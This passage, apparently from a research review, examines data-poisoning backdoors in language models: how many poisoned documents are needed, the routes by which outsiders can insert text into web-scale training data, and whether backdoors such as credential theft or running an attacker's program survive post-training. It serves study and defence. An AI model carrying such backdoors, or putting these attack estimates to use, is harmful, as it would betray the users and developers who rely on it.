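
Part of the answer may be that most clean text doesn't contain the trigger. Training adjusts a model to predict the text it is given, and text without the trigger contains no information about what should follow the trigger. A billion such texts might therefore leave the association mostly intact, though not entirely, since the German-switching backdoor did weaken under clean training.

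Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the same model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists, and a particular user name was the trigger. After this training, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists without the trigger, it answered in German to 72% of the prompts that contained the name and to none of the others. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, never raised the rate above 4%.

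Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression in which the tendency to show the behaviour equals a when the training task is present, plus b when the trigger is present. Every poisoned example contains both, so the examples determine the sum a + b but not the two values separately. In their model, a preference for small weights then assigns most of the behaviour to the task, so the trigger has little effect in an unrelated question. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the behaviour. They push a towards zero, and b then has to account for the behaviour in the poisoned examples.

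This experiment is unusual because none of the poisoned lists contained any German, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison. Most of a pretraining corpus doesn't resemble the poisoned documents. The attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data the researchers added. But the result undermines the intuition behind the percentage assumption, that more clean data always makes a model safer.

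*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how strong a trigger must be to backdoor a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes, when the attacker controls a fraction π of one class. As π shrinks, the required strength grows in proportion to π^(−1/2) if the neuron can only weigh the features it starts with, but only to π^(−1/4) if it can learn a new feature that detects the trigger. Modern networks learn features, so reducing the share of poisoned data should hinder the attacker less than the older theory predicts.

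They describe their result as consistent with a near-constant count, which is fair. The share that 250 documents represent falls about 22-fold between the smallest and largest models in the table above. The first formula would then require a trigger 4.7 times as strong, and the second 2.2 times as strong, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger for every model. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it uses fractions rather than counts. It can explain why the share matters less than expected, but not why 250 documents would work and 100 would not.

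The percentage of poisoned data is still the right measure for some kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary text when part of its training data is corrupt. The loss of quality grows with the poisoning rate, approximately as a power law. Clean data therefore dilutes an attack meant to degrade a model in general, as the older assumption predicted, but an attack that plants a hidden response to a rare trigger largely avoids this dilution.

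### Does 250 hold for other backdoors?

The closest thing to an independent replication supports the claim that the count matters but gives a different number. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as an agent that sends the user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reaches a chosen year. Their attacker trains and publishes the model, so it controls all the data. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired in at least 90% of tests that included the trigger.

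No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, and success became common only from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the share of poisoned examples. Near the boundary, a given number of poisoned examples made success possible but didn't guarantee it. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss (the error that training tries to reduce), yet their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

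The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When the training data had at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired in no more than 2% of tests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs enough poison to install the backdoor but no more poison than clean data. An attacker who can add only a few hundred documents to a web-scale corpus could not exceed that upper limit.

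*ToxScreen* (2026) tested several kinds of backdoor on models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent pattern across behaviours or sizes, so a model's resistance to one backdoor is a poor guide to its resistance to another. A backdoor that removes refusals worked in 72% to 82% of tests on models with 8 billion and 12 billion parameters, but worked poorly on models with 4 billion or fewer. A backdoor that causes misclassification had a success rate at or near 100% on models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and was still strong at 7 billion, 12 billion and 70 billion. However, it succeeded in only 2% to 15% of tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the model most susceptible to the backdoor that removes refusals.

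The Souly result doesn't mean that 250 documents can plant any backdoor in any model. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents with their agentic backdoor, on models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and recorded no successes after post-training. The document counts are not directly comparable, because Hu's documents were shorter. At the rates Hu and colleagues report, they averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contain roughly an eighth as much text as Souly's 250. Hu's run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, on the 4-billion-parameter model is closer to the amount of text that reliably produced gibberish in Souly's experiments. It did not produce a dependable agentic backdoor, which after post-training fired at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. These were single runs, and it isn't clear whether the models failed to learn the behaviour or lost it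 later.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a narrow set of simple behaviours, and they leave open whether more complex ones need more data. They chose behaviours such as gibberish and a sudden change of language because these can be measured at any point in training. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can't be measured until the model has learned to refuse, because a model fresh from pretraining will continue harmful text whether or not it has a backdoor. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had already found it harder to create backdoors that affect code or bypass safety guardrails.

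The near-constant count is an extrapolation for models above 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also ran a small simulation rather than realistic post-training. They trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. This test favoured the defender, because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to oppose.

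Even where 250 documents are enough, the attacker still has to get them into the training data. Anthropic argues that this difficulty already limited attackers more than the number of documents did, since someone who could guarantee that one poisoned page would be included could always make the page longer.

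## Can an outsider get text into a model's training data?

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an attacker could get poisoned data into a training dataset. Their attacker has little money or skill and no inside knowledge, but can tamper with a small number of web pages and can see which pages a dataset draws on, because maintainers publish the list. The researchers found two weaknesses this attacker could exploit, one in large image collections and the other in Wikipedia.

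### Two weaknesses in published datasets

For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, maintainers of large image datasets often publish a list of web addresses with captions instead of the images. Each user then downloads the images, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can decide what later users receive from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the roughly 400 million captioned images listed in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They bought a few expired domains, served only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

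Wikipedia matters more for language models. It offers developers periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia and doesn't allow them to crawl the live site (copy it page by page with software). Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit copied before they revert it stays in that copy permanently. The copying follows a predictable schedule. From 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the articles in a copy of the English Wikipedia. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison, with estimates as high as 25.3%.

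Carlini and colleagues calculated these figures from past behaviour and made no edits themselves. They expect limits on rapid editing, and bans, to keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. But their calculation includes only one attempt per article, and repeated attempts could raise the figure.

They also looked for signs that somebody had already used the expired-domain attack on LAION-400M or on a smaller dataset, and found none.

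### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten image datasets they had studied. Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, which is a short code computed from the file. If the file changes, its hash no longer matches the one in the dataset. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download program to check the hashes and discard images that don't match.

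Checking each image against its original hash stops the attack completely, but it also discards many harmless images. One of the datasets originally had 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash, because website owners often resize and re-encode pictures. Users who want as much data as possible therefore have a reason to leave the check off. Three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes.

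For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying each copy's release so that trusted moderators could apply corrections to it. They estimated that moderators catch about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the copying procedure.

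The paper's reviewers objected that the image attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that these checks had been missing from every large dataset of the past decade. The reply is fair, but maintainers can still close this route by adding the checks, if they accept the drawbacks. They can't do the same for the web at large, because an ordinary page has no trusted original to compare it with and often no moderator.

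### Comments on ordinary web pages

Most training text also comes from the web at large. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset behind *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of language models whose developers publish their data and tools. About 97% of the available documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf and colleagues therefore studied an attacker who posts comments on other people's pages. This attacker has only the public's access to the web, can't access the developer's code, data or model, and doesn't know which pages the developer will collect, but can try out the filtering software that open projects release.

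Their estimate of the inclusion probability multiplies the chances at three stages:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They also replaced real comments in stored copies of the pages with their own, which averaged 37.5 words. When software reduced the pages to plain text, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived. Of the pages where they survived, 5.5% passed the Dolma 3 filters.

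0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the figures for the individual stages multiply to 0.13%. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor. To get that many into the dataset, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013), or about 167,000 at 0.15%. The table shows how many of the 190,000 pages remain after each stage, with the filtering split into its three parts.

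| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | about 6,500 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 4,600 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | about 1,300 |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | about 540 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | about 250 |

The filters remove most pages with planted comments, but they remove nearly as large a share of other pages. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time and pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, a difference Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. The filters score each page as a whole, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it.

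This may also explain why knowledge of the filters helped so little. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise comments over several rounds, using the filters' results for earlier attempts as feedback. The revised comments didn't survive filtering significantly more often.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

Buying advertisements seems unlikely to get an attacker's text into Common Crawl, although anyone with money can place them on thousands of pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, which a browser fills by running scripts after the page has loaded. Common Crawl stores pages without running scripts.

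Some crawlers run the scripts, so Graf and colleagues revisited 10,000 pages with one that does. Most advertisements appeared inside frames that browsers seal off from the rest of the page, so the crawler could not read them. About 5.6% of the advertising slots contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser. P(captured) is therefore close to zero for this route, and a bigger budget would not change that. The researchers excluded sponsored articles, which publishers approve and run as part of the page, because they would be hard to arrange in large numbers.

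After filtering, some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this step with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 257 to 310 poisoned pages of each kind, all of which had passed the filters.

| Kind of poison | What had to survive | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating the user's instructions after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
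| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Harmful content | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

A model asked for good prose is likely to drop random characters or a meaningless string, but it will paraphrase a fluent claim and preserve its meaning. The claim about companies survived well, but it isn't a backdoor. The harmful answers mostly survived without the trigger that was supposed to elicit them.

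Gibberish is also the behaviour for which the figure of 250 documents is best established. If a developer rewrote every page and discarded the originals, an attacker facing a survival rate of 1.2% would have to try about 16 million pages instead of 190,000. Keeping the originals alongside the rewritten versions would remove this protection. A backdoor triggered by an ordinary topic, phrased in ordinary sentences, might survive much better than these did, but Graf and colleagues didn't test one.

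### How much depends on the filters

Graf and colleagues didn't post on real websites, because live tests could have harmed the sites and their users. They used private copies of a common website program to check that a submitted comment can end up in the extracted text, and simulated the rest. The real inclusion probability could be lower than their estimate. Real sites may have spam protection that isn't visible in a stored page, and their moderators may delete comments. The estimate also leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment appears, because the sample contains only pages that Common Crawl had already collected.

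In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI use to feed nonsense or deliberate errors to crawlers. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites that ran such tools. The researchers also searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. They found one of the 36 pages that the relevant crawls had captured from one of the sites. That rate (2.8%) is close to the 3.0% they had predicted by rebuilding FineWeb's filters. The finding is direct evidence that unwanted text from an outsider can pass through a real pipeline, although none of this text was meant to plant a backdoor and the three sites belonged to the tools' developers, who did not need anybody's permission to post.

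Propagandists can also get text into a web crawl by publishing it on their own websites. *Pravda in the pipeline* (DFRLab, 2026) reports an audit of Common Crawl that found pages from a pro-Kremlin network, which has published millions of articles.

A text's chance of passing the filters varies greatly between datasets. Zhang and colleagues ran 968 texts from one of the tools, most of them written like technical documentation and many containing deliberate errors, through the filters of three public datasets. C4's filters kept 50.8% of the texts, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and DCLM's kept 0.1%, which is a single document. At those rates, an attacker who wanted 250 such texts in the final dataset would need the crawler to capture about 500 for C4 and roughly 250,000 for DCLM.

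All three sets of filters removed the poisoned texts because of their format, not because they were wrong. One rule that removed many of them removed genuine technical documentation even more often. Zhang and colleagues also tested three sets of poisoned examples from earlier attack research, two of them for language models. These passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean counterparts. Filters of this kind force an attacker to post more text, but they don't distinguish poisoned text from clean text.

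The leading laboratories don't publish their filters, and the operators of commercial crawlers don't disclose what they fetch or keep. The 0.13% is therefore an estimate for one open pipeline, and the figure for a commercial model could be far higher or lower. Some developers depart from the standard recipes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a team that found the usual rules discarded too much good technical writing and replaced them with separate filters for mathematics, code, science and general web text. Experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggest that pretraining tolerates low-quality text surprisingly well. If developers respond by loosening their filters, more poisoned text will get through.

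### Volume and luck

The figure of 190,000 pages overstates the work in one respect, because it includes pages without comments, which an attacker would skip. About 6,500 comments have to appear, or 18 a day for a year. But many of the pages require an account to post. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) accepted posts without one. An attacker who used only those pages would have to look through about 820,000 pages to find enough.

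In another respect the figure is probably too low. It combines an inclusion probability for short comments with a threshold that Souly and colleagues measured on much longer documents. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, whereas their poisoned documents averaged about 1,680. No experiment has settled whether the threshold depends on the number of separate encounters with the poison or on the total amount of poisoned text. Souly and colleagues suspect it is the number of encounters, in which case 250 short comments in the training data might be enough. If it is the amount of text, the figure rises about 34-fold, to more than 200,000 comments. Posting that many in a year would mean over 500 a day, which would take an organisation or a good deal of automation.

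Luck with individual pages matters less than one might expect. If each page had an independent chance of getting into the training data, 190,000 attempts would give an attacker a roughly even chance of reaching 250 documents, and about 15% more attempts would raise that to over 95%. But the chances aren't independent, because every page destined for the same model goes through the same filters. A developer who strips out comments before filtering, as Graf and colleagues recommend, would remove nearly all of the poison, however much the attacker had posted.

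So this route requires no privileged access and apparently little knowledge of the filters. The attacker does need to be persistent, with an effort somewhere between that of a determined individual and that of an organised campaign, and the target's pipeline has to happen to let comments through. The route therefore suits an attacker willing to poison any model trained on the web better than one who wants to poison a particular company's next model. The second attacker can't see that company's filters and can't check whether the text got in until the model is released, and perhaps not even then.

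## Does a planted backdoor survive later training?

Developers usually train a pretrained model further on clean data before release, and this may remove a backdoor even if they never suspect one. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran what they describe as the first test of whether poisoned pretraining data still affects the finished chatbot.

The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. The attacker could write the poisoned documents but didn't know the model's architecture or how it would be post-trained, and couldn't choose where in the data the documents appeared. The researchers then post-trained the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, and then with direct preference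 optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers.

| Behaviour the attacker wanted | Trigger | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in reply to as many as 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain secrets | Yes | The larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent difference from clean models |
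| Favouring one product, or a false answer, in comparisons | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after post-training. Three of the four attacks met this fairly weak standard, and two of those three were backdoors.

The failed backdoor was meant to switch off refusals, the behaviour that safety training works on most directly. The harmful requests in the poison came from the same public collection as the safe answers in the post-training data. The models may also have been too weak to learn the behaviour, since they were trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full training run for this model family. With the trigger present, they often produced incoherent text where a clean model stayed coherent, so post-training left some trace of the backdoor, but nothing an attacker could use. In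 *Sleeper Agents*, an Anthropic experiment from the same year, backdoors did survive safety training, but the researchers had planted them by fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues repeated only the gibberish attack with less poison. It still clearly worked when 0.001% of the training tokens, or 1 million tokens, were poisoned. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used contained about 420,000 tokens, so a gibberish backdoor seems able to survive ordinary post-training with not much more poison than that.

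### A backdoor that runs commands

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported on a behaviour more dangerous than a chatbot producing gibberish, in which an agent downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it on the user's machine. The model only has to learn one fixed command, but the attacker can replace the program on the server at any time, which gives them lasting and flexible access.

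The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1% poison. They then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. They first fine-tuned the models on more than 140,000 examples, nearly half of them command-line tasks. Next they used DPO on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and then reinforcement learning on 200 tasks with checkable results. The attacker didn't know these post-training steps or the chat format, the set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's.

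The table shows the results after all three steps, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets. The third column shows the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 tries succeeded, and the last column shows the share of individual tries that succeeded.

| Trigger | Parameters | Success within 32 tries | Success in a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path that occurs naturally | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% |
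| File path that occurs naturally | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% |
| File path that occurs naturally | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% |
| Rare string that the attacker plants | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| Rare string that the attacker plants | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| Rare string that the attacker plants | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

The largest agent ran the attacker's command about half the time when the trigger was the file path, but less than once in 50 tries when it was the rare string. The rare string's successes must have been concentrated in a few prompts, because only 10.5% of prompts had at least one success in 32 tries. About 44% would have if every try had the same independent 1.8% chance of success. The backdoor fired about one time in six on those few prompts and never on the other 90%. An attacker using the rare string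 would therefore gain little from repetition unless the agent met the trigger in many different situations.

The gap between the two triggers is hard to interpret because they were tested on different kinds of tasks. Hu and colleagues placed the rare string in unrelated tasks, such as searching through files or logs, and excluded tasks that involved downloading or installing anything. They placed the file path in requests to set up software, where running a downloaded script is a natural step. When they replaced the rare string with a harmless one in the same tasks, the poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of tries. They report no matching test of the set-up requests with a neutral path. The poisoned agents never produced the command on 300 ordinary command-line requests, but some of the 92.7% may come from the kind of request rather than the path.

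Post-training made this backdoor more effective. Straight after pretraining, the backdoor worked within 32 tries on an average of 30.2% of the prompts with the file path in the 4-billion-parameter models, with a range of 1.3% to 85.0% across the three runs. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average to 92.0%, and the later steps hardly changed it. Hu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model doesn't yet know the chat format used in the test, and that fine-tuning teaches it the format, which lets it act on an association it has already learned. The rate before post-training therefore can't serve as a baseline for survival. The 92.7% reflects both learning and survival, two of the four conditions of a successful attack, and these runs don't show how much of the backdoor the clean training removed.

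The style of the poisoned documents greatly affected whether the backdoor survived. The results above come from documents written as ordinary prose. When the documents imitated conversations instead, the backdoor worked in the 4-billion-parameter agents within 32 tries on 3.2% of prompts with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string. If Hu and colleagues had tested only imitation conversations, they might have concluded that clean post-training removes agentic backdoors almost completely. Zhang and colleagues used imitation conversations in all their attacks, which may partly explain why their refusal backdoor failed.

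Training may also continue after release. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), the attacker plants a backdoor before release, and users then fine-tune the model in rounds that the attacker cannot control or predict. One round uses clean data for the task the attacker poisoned, and another uses unrelated programming and mathematics problems. Hu and colleagues did not test this stage, so their figures describe an agent as its developer would release it.

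### Much less poison

Hu and colleagues tested whether less than 0.1% would be enough by training the 4-billion-parameter model with smaller amounts, using the rare string and one run per amount.

| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Success within 32 tries | Success in a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

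The top row is the most successful of the three runs behind the earlier average of 10.5%. Hu and colleagues attribute the odd order of the lower two rows to chance, which is reasonable, since the rates correspond to about 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000. The same tasks without the trigger never produced the command, so the 2,500 documents still had some effect. But at a rate of 0.07%, the command appears about once in 1,400 tries, and an attacker could hardly rely on that.

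They also trained smaller models on smaller datasets, again with one run each. The 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on 50,000 poisoned documents among 40 billion tokens, and its backdoor succeeded within 32 tries on 20.8% of the rare-string prompts. The three main runs at this size had ten times as many poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, but the best of them succeeded less than half as often. The additional clean text in the main runs may have weakened the backdoor, or results may vary so much between runs that they hide the effect of a tenfold change in poison. A single run on the smaller dataset isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

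The file path worked much better at the full amount. On the 4-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues tried it with 250 documents, which failed, and with about 500,000, which succeeded, but they tested no amount in between. Half a million documents were therefore enough for a dependable backdoor, though the minimum could be far lower.

### How the requirement grows with the behaviour

At about 200 tokens per document, 0.1% of Hu and colleagues' dataset is 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times the 250 that were enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues used much longer documents, so the ratio in tokens is smaller, about 240 to 1 (100 million against 420,000).

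Neither ratio measures how much harder the agentic backdoor is to plant, because the researchers chose to test half a million documents. The weak result from 2,500 documents, which contained about as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250, is better evidence that it is harder. However, Souly and colleagues measured their backdoor before any post-training.

Fine-tuning experiments suggest the same thing. Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 poisoned examples to make an agent steal credentials, while the backdoor that made GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German took 50 to 90. The models, training methods and definitions of success all differed, so we can't attribute the roughly tenfold gap to the behaviour alone.

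The best controlled evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who planted different backdoor behaviours in the same models, using the same amount of poison and the same post-training. The gibberish backdoor survived even with a hundredth of that poison, while the refusal backdoor did not survive even with the full amount. The amount of poison a backdoor needs to survive post-training therefore depends on the behaviour, but the study gives a minimum only for gibberish.

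The harm a behaviour causes is a poor guide to how much poison it requires. Running an attacker's program is far worse than answering in German, but the model only has to reproduce one memorised command to do it. Hu and colleagues did not test commands that adapt to the machine, or a coding agent that inserts a different subtle flaw into each project, so their results don't show whether such behaviours would last as well. Whether later training opposes a behaviour may matter as much as how complex the behaviour is. Complying with a harmful request is simple, but safety training teaches the model to refuse thousands of similar requests. By contrast, Hu and colleagues' clean data contained no examples of how the agent should respond to the trigger.

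### What this would ask of an outsider

Combining these document counts with the 0.13% inclusion probability that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments on web pages gives a rough estimate of an outsider's task. The first row repeats the earlier figure for 250 documents for comparison.

| Documents in the training data | Result | Pages to try | Comments to post | Comments a day for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
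| 250 | Gibberish, before post-training | about 190,000 | about 6,500 | 18 |
| 2,500 | Agent's command within 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts (rare string) | about 1.9 million | about 65,000 | about 180 |
| 500,000 | Agent's command within 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts (file path) or 10.5% (rare string) | about 385 million | about 13 million | about 36,000 |

A patient individual might be able to carry out the attack in the first row. The attack in the last row would require an organisation with extensive automation, and its 36,000 comments a day on the same theme would be easy for spam filters and moderators to notice.

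The estimate assumes that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues found this for simpler backdoors, but the runs with agents at low poisoning rates are too noisy to confirm it. If an agentic backdoor required 0.1% of the tokens, an attacker would need 50 million poisoned documents in a dataset of 10 trillion tokens.

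The estimate also treats a comment of about 50 tokens as equal to a document of 200. If the total amount of text matters, the figures in the lower two rows rise fourfold. Hu and colleagues inserted their documents into a dataset that its maintainers had already filtered, so nobody knows whether such documents would pass the filters as often as the comments that Graf and colleagues tested. Finally, the estimate assumes that the developer trains on everything that passes the filters. Zhang and colleagues trained on only about 5% of the dataset they drew from. A developer who did the same would also leave out about 95% of the poison, so the attacker would have to post about 20 times as much.

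These assumptions mostly make the outsider's task look easier than it would be. The main reason it might instead be easier than estimated is the untested range for the file path trigger. If 5,000 documents were enough for that trigger, the attacker would need to post about 130,000 comments, or 360 a day.

### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

In Hu and colleagues' main runs, the average success rate rose with model size, and they expect models at the scale of leading commercial ones to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to two statements that differed only in which company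 they favoured, with a score of 50% meaning no preference.

The table shows how far 0.1% poison moved this score, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
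| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Pretraining shifted all the models about equally, but the larger ones lost much more of the effect in fine-tuning. At 1.3 billion parameters, the remaining shift was 2.3 points with 0.001% poison, 3.3 points with 0.01% and 2.6 points with 0.1%. Since a hundredfold increase in poison made no clear difference, much of this shift may be noise.

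The studies differ most obviously in the behaviour they planted. A preference between companies has no trigger, so it can affect any relevant answer, and fine-tuning on ordinary conversations may correct it even if none of them mention aircraft. A backdoor stays inactive without its trigger, so clean training has less to correct. If larger models learn more from each fine-tuning example, as they seem to in pretraining, they might lose a preference faster and still keep a backdoor. This would reconcile the two results, but Zhang and colleagues planted the same sort of preference in models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters and found that it survived both fine-tuning and DPO, with no clear pattern by size. The absence of a trigger therefore can't be the whole explanation.

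The measures also differ. Graf and colleagues' score registers a slight change in probabilities, whereas Hu and colleagues required the agent to write out a working command. Part of the rise with model size may reflect general ability, because a larger model may be better at reproducing an exact command in an unfamiliar format. Allowing 32 tries doesn't create the trend, because the single-try rates rise even more steeply.

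Graf and colleagues' larger models kept a smaller share of the poison's effect, even though they trained on more poison. The researchers gave each model 40 training tokens per parameter, so at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest model trained on about 2.6 million poisoned tokens and the largest on about 52 million, 20 times as many. The variety of the poison may matter more than the amount. The researchers used 40 short texts for each pair of companies, and at about 50 tokens each, every text must have appeared roughly 26,000 times in the largest model's training. Hu and colleagues varied the topic and style of their documents because they wanted the association to carry over to situations that the poison didn't describe.

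Hu and colleagues' trend mixes the effect of model size with the effect of training length relative to size. All three of their models trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 170 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. In the single runs with 50,000 documents and the rare string, where the training data grew with the model, there was no trend. Success within 32 tries was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion.

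The model sizes in the two studies also overlap only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. The rise that Hu and colleagues found is steepest above that range, where Graf and colleagues have no data. Training both behaviours into one series of models, with the same post-training for each, would show whether the results disagree because of model size or because of the behaviour. For now, the evidence that backdoors survive better in larger models rests on three model sizes, the largest of which is very small by commercial standards.

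## What must the attacker know about the model and its users?

The attacker in the agentic experiments by Hu and colleagues didn't know the model's architecture, its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) or the format of its conversations, and the backdoor still worked. But the more successful of the two triggers was a kind of file path that occurs naturally on one organisation's machines. An attacker who picks such a trigger has to know, or guess correctly, who will run the agent.

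Planting a backdoor and using it can call for different knowledge. Knowing the architecture, the tokenizer, the mixture of training data, the filters and the later training might help an attacker plant one. Once it is planted, the attacker might benefit from knowing who runs the model, what the model reads and whether the trigger will occur. An engineer at the developer may know the whole training process but have little idea what customers type. A customer's employee may know exactly what the model will read but nothing about how the developer trained it.

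### Architecture and tokenizer

In 2021, *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* reported high success rates for an attacker who controlled a small part of the victim model's training data but did not know the model's architecture or parameters.

| Task of the victim's model | Poisoned share of the data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting abusive comments | 3% | at least 97% |
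| Translation | under 0.5% | 95.1% |
| Answering questions | 0.029% (27 examples) | 91.1% |

The last row overstates what the attacker can do. The researchers used the 27 poisoned examples to update a model that had already trained on 92,024 others, so the poison came last. Someone who plants text on websites can't control that order. This attacker also knew more than the threat model implies. Each poisoned example paired an input with a wrong output for one particular task, which requires knowing what the victim is building. The paper has two kinds of trigger because a spelling check would catch one of them, so knowing how the victim cleans incoming text also helps.

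*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that does depend on details of the model. The paper presents it as a way for a dataset's owner to find out whether somebody has trained on the data. The owner wants the model to learn a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data. The researchers calculate how training on the secret prompt and response would adjust the weights of a stand-in for the victim's model. A program then searches for poison text that would adjust those weights in nearly the same direction.

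The search requires full access to a stand-in that uses the victim's tokenizer and resembles its architecture. Bouaziz and colleagues trained their stand-ins on at least 20 billion tokens, with much the same settings as the victims. They then trained the victims from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poisoned. The largest victim, with 1.4 billion parameters, matched the secrets so well that the probability of doing so by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. This is very strong evidence that the model had learned something, but it isn't an attack success rate. The test counted a secret token as a match if it was among the model's most likely continuations, so the model might rarely have written it.

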